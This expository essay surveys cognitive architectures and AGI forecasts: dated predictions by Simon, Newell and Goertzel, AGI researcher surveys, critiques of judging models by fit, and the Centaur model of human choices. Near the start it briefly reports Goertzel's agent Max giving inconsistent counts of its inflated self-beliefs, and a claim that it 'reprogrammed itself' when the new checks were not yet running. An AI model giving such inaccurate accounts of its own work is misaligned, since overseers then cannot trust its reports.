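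He reports discussing a mathematical paper on honesty, which he had written with help from language models, with one of these agents, Max Botnick. Max objected that the paper assumed an agent could detect its own inconsistencies. It cited an earlier audit in which it hadn't noticed that several of its beliefs about itself were inflated until a colleague challenged them. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about compulsory checks. Max's objection was useful, and it drew on a record of the agent's own past.

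Other parts of the account are less convincing. Max first said that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and had come to light only because the colleague challenged it, then later said that the colleague had caught two. The post's subtitle says that the agent "reprogrammed itself," but when Goertzel asked about this a few days later, Max replied that the new checks were not yet running in its main loop. Goertzel compares the agent with ordinary chatbots only from his own impressions, so the conversation doesn't show how much the Hyperon layer added to what the language model could do alone. He says clearly that Max is not human-level AGI.

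The experiments Goertzel plans next would provide better evidence. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written just after the AGI-26 conference, he admits that the team does not yet have a set of tests for general intelligence. He proposes to add one mechanism at a time to OmegaClaw and compare the new version with the old under the same conditions. For several mechanisms, he would test every combination. Suppose the basic agent solves 40 problems, adding a reasoning method raises this to 45, and adding an attention method instead raises it to 47. If the gains simply add up, an agent with both should solve 52. Solving 60 would be evidence of synergy, and solving 48 would suggest that the methods interfere with each other. One of the possible results Goertzel lists is that the mechanisms fail to work together.

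## Forecasts of when, and how they turned out

Goertzel named years for human-level AI long before anyone had tested whether OpenCog's parts helped one another. Simon and Newell had also set deadlines half a century earlier, based on a few small programs. To judge such forecasts fairly, we need to know exactly what the forecaster claimed and when, what conditions they attached, what would count as success, and what happened. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, begin similarly, by reducing each prediction to a claim that observation could disprove.

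The table lists the main dated forecasts by people who built cognitive architectures or AGI designs, and how each turned out. "Open" means the deadline has not passed.

| Made | Forecast | Condition | Test of success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957, Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion by 1967 | The rules let it compete | Clear | Missed by 30 years |
| 1957, Simon and Newell | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem by 1967 | None | "Important" is a judgment | Missed |
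| 1957, Simon and Newell | A computer writes music of real aesthetic value by 1967 | None | Critics accept it | Too vague to score |
| 1957, Simon and Newell | Most psychological theories are programs, or statements about programs, by 1967 | None | Fairly clear | Missed |
| 1965, Simon | Machines can do any work a person can by 1985 | None in the claim itself | Very demanding | Missed |
| 2006, Novamente | Human-level AI in six years, or by 2014 at the latest | "Proper funding" | Abstract reasoning and complex English | Missed; condition unmet |
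| 2006, Goertzel | A "positive singularity" in ten years | "If we really tried" | Unclear | Did not happen |
| Early 2010s, OpenCog | "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–21 | Funding | Human-level ability | Missed; condition unmet |
| 2014, Goertzel and Yu | Roadmap to human-level AGI complete in a decade or less | None in the summary | Practical tasks that only people could then do | Roadmap not completed |
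| 2024, Goertzel | AGI most likely in 2029 or 2030 | None | As capable as people across many areas | Open |
| January 2026, Goertzel | AGI most likely in 2027–28 | None | Human-level ability | Open |

### Simon and Newell's deadlines

Simon gave the first four forecasts in a 1957 lecture, which he and Newell published the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the main passages. The lecture distinguished *well-structured* problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, from *ill-structured* ones. A sick-leave policy, for example, is made of words, and the executive drafting it has no formula for judging when it is good enough. Simon and Newell thought that most important decisions were ill-structured, and that programs such as the Logic Theorist had begun to show how a computer could handle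 them. They warned that successful examples were "still very few," but expected progress to be fast enough for the forecasts to come true within ten years.

The chess forecast is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the forecast, which had allowed ten. The match was not for the world title, but it would be pedantic to hold that against the forecast. A more serious problem is that the win revealed little about general intelligence. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other kind of problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

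Newell himself provided evidence against the forecast about psychology when he complained in 1973, six years after the deadline, that most theories still left out the control structure a working program needs. The music forecast could hardly fail. According to the lecture, the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and a competent judge had told Simon the results were aesthetically interesting. The forecast also did not specify how many critics had to agree or how good the music had to be.

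None of the four was a forecast of general intelligence. The lecture did claim that machines would one day handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, but it gave no date more specific than "in a visible future." Simon put a date on a similar claim in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. AGIRecord, a website that collects such predictions, quotes him as saying that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." This forecast failed by a wide margin, and two years after the deadline Soar was still mostly solving toy puzzles.

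Simon stood by his four earlier forecasts. In an email exchange about the chess prediction a year after Deep Blue's win, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He had a point about the direction of progress, at least in chess, but a forecast that something will happen "within ten years" is mostly about how fast progress will be.

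Forecasters may be poor judges of their own record. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, asked volunteers to assess predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The predictions were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

The error would also have been hard to spot in advance. The same paper examines the forecasts in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early gathering of AI researchers, and concludes that they would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, although they were wildly wrong. A critique of AI by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher outside the field, proved much more prescient.

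Open Philanthropy quotes a 1994 history by Newquist, which says that most early researchers expected to find out how people think "within a matter of years." This expectation was one reason for the early optimism, and it bears directly on cognitive architectures. If they planned to build a machine by copying the mind, underestimating how long it would take to understand the mind would have shortened the whole timetable.

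Newell's later work with Laird and Rosenbloom was more careful about dates. Laird and Robert Wray suggested a good reason for this caution in their 2010 requirements for a general architecture. They warned that an architecture might meet some of the requirements but be impossible to extend to the others without failing those it already met. If so, nobody can predict when general intelligence will arrive by counting the requirements met so far. Adams's group, which included Goertzel, adopted a slightly modified version of the list for its roadmap. The group ordered its milestones by the stages of human development, from infancy to adulthood, and did not commit to a particular path between them.

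### Goertzel's moving date

Goertzel's forecasts are the most useful ones to follow because he made so many of them. In 2006, his company Novamente was looking for investors. SFAM (2006), in *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!*, a blog post that relays the plan at second hand, gives these milestones:

- By 2006 or 2007, an "infant" that acts on its own in a simulated world.
- By 2009 at the latest, the equivalent of a young child.
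- As early as 2010, an AI that can substantially modify itself.
- By 2014 at the latest, an AI that reasons abstractly and communicates in complex English.

The virtual dogs of 2007 and 2008 came closest to the first milestone. When the six years ended in 2012, his team was still working on agents that could build steps and shelters in a simulated world.

Goertzel also gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity." The singularity usually means a point after which AI improves too quickly for people to predict what follows. The New Atlantis (2009) reports that he said at a conference three years later that only seven years were left, and that the original figure had been ten years "if we really tried." Both forecasts point to 2016. But if the original forecast depended on a serious effort that had not yet begun, the estimate in 2009 should still have been ten years.

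In the early days of OpenCog, Goertzel's best judgment was that its design could produce human-level AGI in three to ten years, given adequate funding. He stressed that he had no proof that the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind the estimate. If it took five times as long, or 15 to 50 years, he would still consider the work about equally worthwhile. If it took ten times as long, he would think seriously about switching to something else, such as brain scanning. Missing the original estimate was therefore unlikely to change his mind about the route.

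OpenCog's roadmap was more specific, with an artificial scientist due in 2017–18 and "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–21. OpenCog produced neither, and by about 2020 its developers had decided to replace it with Hyperon.

Goertzel and Yu (2014) gave a more tentative version for an academic audience in *From here to AGI*. They proposed to develop one architecture through six kinds of application at once: game characters, mobile robots, genomics, conversation, theorem proving and learning to write programs. Working on all six was meant to keep the architecture from becoming specialized. They acknowledged the "profound difficulty" of estimating times for such a project, but projected that it could be finished in a decade or less.

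OpenCog did not complete that plan by 2024 either. Goertzel and Yu's goal was systems that could do a variety of practical tasks that only people could do in 2014. By 2024, language models could hold a conversation and write useful programs, which covers part of two of the six areas. On a generous reading, the date was roughly right for part of the goal, but language models have a different design from OpenCog.

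According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* (2024), Goertzel gave a new forecast in March 2024 that AGI was three to eight years away. He thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible. He cited the rapid improvement of language models, his own work on Hyperon, and Kurzweil's projections, which also pointed to 2029. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and that AGI might need something like a quantum computer with a million qubits.

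Less than two years later, in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) moved his best guess earlier, to 2027–28, and called a breakthrough in 2026 "possible, not probable." His previous revisions had moved the date later, from 2012 or 2014 to 2016, then to 2019–21, 2024 and 2029–30.

The basis of the forecast had also changed. In 2006 he was predicting what his own team would achieve with enough money, but by 2026 he was predicting what the whole field would achieve, and he named Yann LeCun's work on models of the physical world alongside Hyperon. He still doubted that larger language models alone would be enough. If human-level AGI does arrive in 2027 or 2028, he will have been right about the date, but whether he was also right about the route will depend on what the system contains.

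### What the missing money explains

In 2020, Goertzel explained that the funding his plans depended on had never come. The Novamente plan had already specified "proper funding," so he did not add this condition afterwards. Armstrong and Sotala accept such forecasts as legitimate and call them *plans*, conditional predictions that anyone who carries out the plan will reach the goal. Such a prediction is wrong if a team gets the money and does the work but does not reach the goal.

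OpenCog's forecast was conditional on funding. That condition was not met, so the plan remains untested. The lack of human-level AI doesn't refute the forecast, and it isn't evidence for or against the design, because without the money we would have seen the same result whether the design was excellent or hopeless.

People who hear a conditional forecast also need to know how likely the condition is. The overall chance of success is

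P(AGI) = P(funding) × P(AGI | funding) + P(no funding) × P(AGI | no funding)

where P(AGI | funding) means the probability of AGI by the stated date if the money arrives. Suppose a designer is 60 percent confident of success with funding and 1 percent confident without it, and that the chance of getting the money is 10 percent. The overall chance is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 7 percent. An audience that remembers only the 60 percent will badly misjudge what is coming.

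A plan that is purely conditional on funding should give its dates as years after the money arrives. The OpenCog roadmap used calendar years, so it also implied that the project would be funded soon enough. That second forecast failed, and OpenCog's lack of money doesn't excuse the failure, because funding was what it predicted.

Goertzel's estimates of the funding needed varied. He once put the cost at about $25 million. In the early days of OpenCog he had said that $10 million a year for a decade ($100 million in total) would be ample, and that $1.5 million a year might produce amazing results in as little as three years ($4.5 million in total). He also thought that volunteers might succeed without funding, though he called this a particularly difficult path.

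At $200,000 a year per researcher, $25 million would pay for a team of 25 for five years. That is a reasonable budget for a large piece of software that its designers already know how to build. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between *grind*, progress through hard work and money, and *insight*, progress that needs new ideas. People can estimate grind fairly well, but no one knows how long a new idea will take. A budget as definite as $25 million therefore depends on the assumption that the design, which was untested at the time, already contains the necessary ideas.

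The technical problems that led to Hyperon also make it harder to blame everything on a lack of money. A larger team might have fixed them years earlier, or it might have spent the $25 million extending a system it would later have had to replace.

The 2006 plan could have been tested fairly with less than the full amount. Its early milestones were only one and three years away, and an investor could have funded the infant stage before deciding whether to fund the child stage. If the team had reached the early milestones on time and on budget, the later dates would have been easier to believe.

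### What other AGI researchers expected

Goertzel was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. In March 2009, he and two co-authors surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers working toward general intelligence (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). Eleven were in academia, six of them PhD students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups. All but four of the 21 were doing AI research.

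The survey asked when AI would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, match a third-grade pupil, produce science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass people. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median answers for the Turing test were a 10 percent chance by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075.

The halfway date of 2040 has not arrived yet, and whether it proves right will depend on the test used. When some respondents asked which version of the Turing test the survey meant, the researchers encouraged them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. Even the hour-long version tests conversation more than the full range of human abilities, so 2040 is not quite a forecast of general intelligence.

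One respondent anticipated this kind of problem, suggesting that advances in language processing might let AI pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. Another argued that the Nobel milestone could come before the Turing test, since a machine posing as a person would have to hide its superior abilities.

The survey's answers about money bear on Goertzel's defense. Respondents were asked to imagine $100 billion in funding, or $1 billion in some copies because of a typing error, and their dates moved by only a few years. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report in the full academic account, *How long until human-level AI?*, that the experts were especially doubtful about concentrating the money on a few approaches. Some thought it would draw researchers into administration, and several mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had failed despite being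 well funded. The respondents stood to gain from a larger budget, so their doubts were probably sincere.

This doesn't refute Goertzel, who asked for far less than $100 billion. Several respondents favored modest grants to a variety of groups, and his project could have received one. But many also thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. If they were right, OpenCog lacked ideas as well as money, and no budget could have guaranteed his date.

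In the same survey, a strong majority thought that integrative designs, which combine several methods, were more likely to contribute critically to human-level AGI than any single technique. Probability theory did best among the individual techniques listed, which included neural networks, but none received strong support from more than a few respondents.

The blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed Pei Wang and others for a series that ran from 2011 to 2013. He asked when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress (Gyrodiot 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that, among the twenty people who answered in full, the median years were 2025 for a 10 percent chance, 2035 for 50 percent and 2070 for 90 percent. The sample is small and mixed, so the medians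 are weak evidence of what the builders of any one design expected.

### Experts, outsiders and optimists

Armstrong and Sotala examined whether expertise improved such forecasts. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. He and Sotala then compared how many years ahead the forecasters had expected AI to arrive.

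Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34 percent) put general intelligence 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39 percent). The two distributions looked almost identical to each other and to that of 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed. Experts also often disagreed with one another by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts added any value in estimating these dates.

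They did not find that the experts were less accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. The comparison with failed forecasts is also weaker than it looks, because only forecasts that were fairly old or set an early date could have failed by 2012. The wide disagreement is better evidence, because forecasts fifty years apart cannot all be close to the truth.

Psychological research suggests why experts are bad at forecasting human-level AI. People develop good judgment on repeated tasks that give quick feedback and can be broken into parts. Forecasters of human-level AI usually get no feedback, since the event has never happened. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The data did not support it, as only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's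 expected death.

Goertzel's dates were usually ten years away or less, which was early even by these standards. AGI researchers as a group also predicted early dates. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that, among forecasts in this database made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found that about 85 percent of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. She describes the sorting of people into groups as quick and imprecise, but a few misclassified people are unlikely to explain an 18-year gap.

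Grace considers three explanations. AGI researchers may know something others have not yet learned. They may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people generally do. Or the field may attract people who already believe AGI is close. She finds that the data fit all three, though she thinks the third must account for some of the difference.

Selection can produce a large gap in forecasts even if everyone is sensible. Suppose five equally well-informed AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, so their median is 2050. If only the first two think human-level AI is worth a career and become the AGI researchers, a survey of their field would give a median of 2035. That is 15 years earlier than the median for all five, even though neither researcher learned anything by joining the field.

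A similar selection bias affects public predictions. Grace notes that people who volunteer a prediction tend to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. This may be why the AGI-09 respondents' halfway date of 2040 was later than the 2033 median for AGI researchers in the database, though the questions also differed.

Later surveys of the wider field make 2040 look fairly moderate. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and the combined estimate gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. The 2047 and 2050 forecasts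 both concern a harder test than an hour of conversation. The AGI-09 group was therefore closer to later mainstream opinion than Goertzel's own dates would suggest, although that opinion could still be wrong.

We should also be cautious about the AGI-09 respondents' preference for integrative designs, which may have reflected who attended as much as what they had learned. Many people go to a conference on general intelligence because they are already building a system that combines several methods, and one of the people who wrote the survey was the leading advocate of such a system.

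## What a good fit to human data shows about capability

Researchers on Soar and ACT-R mostly gave no dates against which their forecasts could be checked. Much of the evidence for their route was that their models behaved like people. That evidence supports a route to general intelligence only if two assumptions hold, both open to doubt: that a close fit to human behavior shows a theory of the mind is right, and that a correct theory of the mind makes a machine more capable.

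### Models that fit any result

*How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) criticizes believing a theory because it closely matches the data. Most such theories have *free parameters*, numbers that the modeler adjusts to suit the results. The paper argues that readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether those results were ever likely.

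Suppose a cook takes 10, 7 and 6 minutes to truss a turkey on the first three attempts. One psychologist proposes that the time T on attempt N is

T = a + bN + cN²

With a = 15, b = −6 and c = 1, the formula reproduces all three times exactly. But if the cook had become slower, taking 6, 7 and 10 minutes, a = 7, b = −2 and c = 1 would have fit equally well. The formula can match any set of three times, so matching these is not evidence for it.

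Another psychologist uses the power law of practice, with an exponent of 0.5 from earlier experiments. Starting from 10 minutes for the first attempt, it predicts 7.1 minutes for the second and 5.8 for the third. The fit is slightly worse, but a cook who became slower would have refuted the theory. For the fourth attempt, the first formula predicts 7 minutes and the power law predicts 5.

Probability theory shows how much each fit is worth:

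new odds = old odds × P(fit if the theory is true) / P(fit if it is false)

The first formula fits whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the power law would almost certainly fit when true and would fit one time in ten when false, a good fit raises its odds about tenfold. The increase would be smaller if the cook's times varied by several minutes from day to day, because even a slower third attempt might be due to chance.

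Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits had led to demonstrable progress. The psychologists Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the three from outside psychology were good practice, because it was clear which observations would have contradicted them, and that the three from psychology had various flaws. This makes their historical claim hard to refute, since a successful theory that observations could clearly have contradicted doesn't count against it. But their logical point doesn't depend on the history, and Vanpaemel (2020) still starts from it in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*.

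### Fixed numbers and advance predictions

Modelers can answer this objection by giving their theories less freedom. If they set a parameter's value on one task and keep it for nine others, those nine become real tests of the model, whereas choosing a new value for each task would give them ten chances to adjust it. This is why it matters that ACT-R modelers usually leave the decay rate at 0.5.

Researchers can also make predictions before collecting the data. In the brain-imaging study of algebra, ACT-R implied steady activity in the basal ganglia, and the scans contradicted it. The failure counts against that part of the theory, but it also shows that the scans could have contradicted the rest, which makes the successful predictions more persuasive.

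Counting parameters misses another source of freedom, though. A modeler usually writes new production rules for each experiment and can try different ones if the first set doesn't fit. Newell's answer was to have one program perform many tasks. In the 2015 retrospective *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Dario Salvucci observed that architecture researchers had given this idea much less attention than Newell's other suggestions. Glenn Gunzelmann complained that they increasingly used architectures to explain isolated phenomena. Marieke van Vugt shared the critics' worry that nobody could falsify these theories, and called for better ways to test how far a model depends on its parameters. All three worked in or near the field, and by their account few models had to perform many tasks, the constraint Newell had relied on to make a good fit convincing.

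### Human limits and human abilities

Even a model that passes every such test may describe something an engineer doesn't need, because laboratory tasks are short and narrow, and many of the numbers that modelers fit are limits on human performance. In a digit-span test, for example, people hear a series of digits and repeat it, and most adults manage about seven. A few lines of code can repeat a thousand. To make such a program resemble a person, a modeler has to add forgetting until it starts to fail at around the eighth digit, which makes it more faithful to human psychology but less capable.

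Some limits, such as forgetting, may still be useful. An engineer can test this by removing the limit and checking whether the system performs its task worse, but a match with human data cannot show whether the limit helps.

Newell knew that a theory has to explain what people can do as well as where they fail. He complained that theorists of short-term memory had not shown that a person with the limits they proposed could function intelligently. Anderson and Lebiere likewise called a theory "simply wrong" if it correctly predicts which words people recall from a list but implies that they could not keep track of a story they are reading.

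In many models, the programmer chooses the method for doing the task in advance and writes it as production rules. The architecture then predicts how long each step will take and where errors will occur. Those predictions may be excellent, but finding the method is the part of the task that most needs general intelligence, and human participants do it within minutes of hearing the rules of an unfamiliar task. ACT-R's radar model did better by compiling its own rules from instructions, though the researchers had first translated the instructions for it.

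### The Newell Test

In their 2003 paper on the Newell Test, Anderson and Lebiere tried to get psychologists to judge theories by what the theories could do. They condensed two lists that Newell had published in 1980 and 1990 into twelve criteria and suggested how to measure each. They graded ACT-R and *classical connectionism*, a family of neural networks that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. Large language models are much larger descendants of such networks.

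| Criterion | What it asks | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behavior | Can it carry out any computation, allowing for slips? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behavior | Does it act usefully in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does it perform as its knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
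| Dynamic behavior | Can it cope with unpredictable surroundings? | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Could it take a language test? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what awareness does? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it learn in all the ways people do? | Better | Better |
| Development | Can it explain how children's abilities grow? | Better | Worse |
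| Evolution | Does it relate to evolution and other animals? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts correspond to parts of the brain? | Best | Worse |

Both theories received one "best," four "betters," two "mixed," four "worses" and one "worst," so the totals favor neither. The grades are judgments by two of ACT-R's developers, though they were hard on their own theory in several places. They considered ACT-R weak on language, for which they had suggested an ordinary test, reading a passage and answering questions about it.

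Anderson and Lebiere noted that both theories had matched laboratory data rather well, but both received low grades on five of the twelve criteria. Matching experimental data had therefore not brought either theory close to a full set of human abilities. Anderson and Lebiere also acknowledged that a system might satisfy all twelve criteria and still not correspond to the human mind.

Taatgen (2003), in *Poppering the Newell Test*, objected that the test rewarded a theory for the areas it covered instead of trying to exclude false predictions. He thought the same list of criteria could support a stricter test. The criterion of flexible behavior illustrates his objection. If a system can carry out any computation, a programmer can make it reproduce almost any experimental result, and Roberts and Pashler distrusted that kind of freedom. Engineers want this flexibility, but psychologists need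 to restrict it before they can learn anything from a fit. Another commentator wanted theories to explain cognitive disorders too. That would also make the test stricter for psychologists, but engineers would learn little from it about how to build a capable machine.

### A language model trained on human choices

In 1992, Steven Vere proposed a "Cognitive Decathlon," in which architectures would compete for the best total score across many tasks. The closest thing to a winner so far is Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). Its developers said it had won the equivalent of 16 such decathlons.

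The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and a dataset called Psych-101. It contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, with tasks such as gambling on slot machines, remembering letters and sorting objects into categories. The researchers wrote out each participant's session in plain English, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. They then *fine-tuned* Llama, or trained it further, on these transcripts. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and added 0.15 percent as many new ones, which they trained to make the model assign higher probability to the keys people had pressed. The training took about five days on one processor.

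To test Centaur, the team held back 10 percent of the participants and several entire experiments. They scored each prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability the model had given to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
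| A slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means the model gave the actual choice a typical probability of 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for a score of 0.56. On new participants, Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also reported that the model's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long the person would take to make it. Its uncertainty and the differences between individuals together explained 58 percent of the variation in response times, compared with 38 percent using the specialist models.

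The comparison somewhat favors Centaur, because the specialist models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit a specialist model to one person and test it on that person's other choices. Even so, no earlier cognitive model had predicted behavior so well across such a wide range of experiments.

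### Predicting people and behaving like them

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) asks why anyone would have expected Centaur to fail. Networks of this type can extract regularities from all kinds of large datasets, including weather records, and the transcripts contain many regularities linking what people see to what they choose. This is a strong objection to treating Centaur's success as support for any theory of the mind. But Centaur could still have failed as a predictor, because a model that had only memorized its training data would have done badly on new experiments.

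Namazova's group found a larger problem by letting Centaur make its own choices. If a gambler keeps playing whichever of two slot machines pays better, the rule "repeat the last choice" predicts nearly every move, but a program that follows this rule never switches when the other machine becomes better. In one test, a machine paid out 80 percent of the time for 50 turns and then 20 percent. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did, but when it played for itself, it adapted less well, and in some runs it never switched.

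In another gambling task, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. This conflicts with Binz and colleagues' report of human-like exploration on the same task. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people. A generally intelligent machine has to decide what to do when there is no human record to continue, so these failures matter more for capability than the prediction scores do.

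Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on statistical cues in the transcripts. They tested it on the four tasks it predicted best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer J, Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four. When they deleted everything except the past choices, it still beat them on two. Centaur scored best with the original text, but they concluded that it does not truly understand instructions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur's developers had not answered its questions about this criticism by publication.

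The instruction to answer J is a poor test of understanding, because Centaur is meant to predict a person's responses and the person in the transcript was not always pressing J. A psychologist given the same transcript would also have ignored the instruction.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined the shortcut criticism on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained after they removed information:

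R = (ln k − changed score) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options. With two options, guessing scores 0.69, so a model whose score worsens from 0.44 to 0.48 keeps 84 percent of its advantage over guessing, an R of 0.84. R also averaged 0.84 when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions. It fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing, when they hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received. When they left only past choices, it fell to −0.26.

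These results largely refute the idea that past choices are enough, and they support Liu and Ding's view that the instructions matter little. A score below chance suggests that altering the transcripts disrupted the models' performance as well as removing information, so the figures may overstate how much the models had used the hidden details.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, just as birds and airplanes fly in different ways. They gave other language models a description of one of the decision tasks, without fine-tuning them on it, and some predicted people's behavior about as well as Centaur did. Oh and Gobet agree that models like Centaur are not theories in the sense that ACT-R and Soar are, because they don't specify a mechanism. They recommend using such models to estimate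 how predictable people are, which shows how much a real theory still has to explain.

Centaur's developers used it this way to study an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. Another language model generated the explanation that people count the positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The team turned this into a simple model and examined the choices that Centaur predicted but the simple model did not. In those cases, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. After the team revised the simple model to weigh both considerations, it fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and a psychologist could understand it.

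### When capability comes first

Newell expected close models of people to lead to general machines. Centaur was developed in the reverse order, starting from Llama, a language model that was already broadly capable. Before any fine-tuning, Llama predicted people almost as well as the specialist models, scoring 0.58 against their 0.56 (lower is better). Fine-tuning then made it fit people much better but had little effect on what it could do. According to the 2024 version of the paper, its scores on standard machine-learning benchmarks stayed stable, with gains on some of them.

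Oh and Gobet's results separate a good fit from general capability even more clearly. With enough added parameters, a model of 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants in the Psych-101 experiments as well as their reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger. Eight models trained with the same setup scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on these experiments, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on 18 new experiments, where the largest model in each family did best. Larger models also did better on the new experiments before fine-tuning. The general ability of a larger model therefore seems to help it predict people's behavior in unfamiliar situations, while a close fit on familiar tasks hardly distinguishes a strong model from a weak one.

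This is evidence against Newell's assumption that a program matching people on many tasks would contain the mechanisms of general intelligence. He could reply that Psych-101 consists mostly of simple choices, and that he wanted a program to match people on everything they do. A program that could write a contract or run a kitchen as people do would be capable. But it would be capable because those tasks are hard and varied, and it would be just as capable if it did them ten times faster than a person.

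*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur is not general at all because it always does the same task, continuing a story about a person in an experiment. Taken strictly, this objection would also exclude the program Newell wanted in 1973, which would always read instructions and follow them. But Newell's program would have performed the experiments itself, whereas Centaur's training rewards it only for predicting what someone else did.

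Making a language model more useful can make it less like people. Developers usually follow the initial training on text with *post-training*, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), by Binz's group, compared models from three families before and after this step. The post-trained versions were consistently worse at predicting human choices, regardless of model size or post-training method. For this reason, Oh and Gobet built their models of human behavior from versions without post-training.

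## Where the knowledge came from: hand-built rules and trained networks

Most useful work requires far more knowledge than the laboratory tasks researchers used to test their models. In the formula behavior = architecture × content, this knowledge is the content, and for most cognitive architectures people had to write it by hand.

In 1982 Newell introduced the *knowledge level*, a way of describing an agent only by what it knows and what it wants. An observer can predict the agent's actions by assuming that it will use its knowledge to reach its goals, without asking how its memory works. Lieto, Kennedy and colleagues write in *Higher-level Knowledge, Rational and Social Levels Constraints of the Common Model* that architecture researchers neglected this level for decades because mechanisms interested them more. Newell had acknowledged that the systems' knowledge bases were too small.

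### General structures without general content

In *The Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari (2018) examined Soar, ACT-R, LIDA and CLARION and called them "general structures without a general content." Lebiere is one of ACT-R's developers, so this was partly self-criticism. Agents built on these architectures usually knew only what a programmer had given them for one task or domain. Lieto and his colleagues objected that there was too little of this knowledge and that nearly all of it was of one type.

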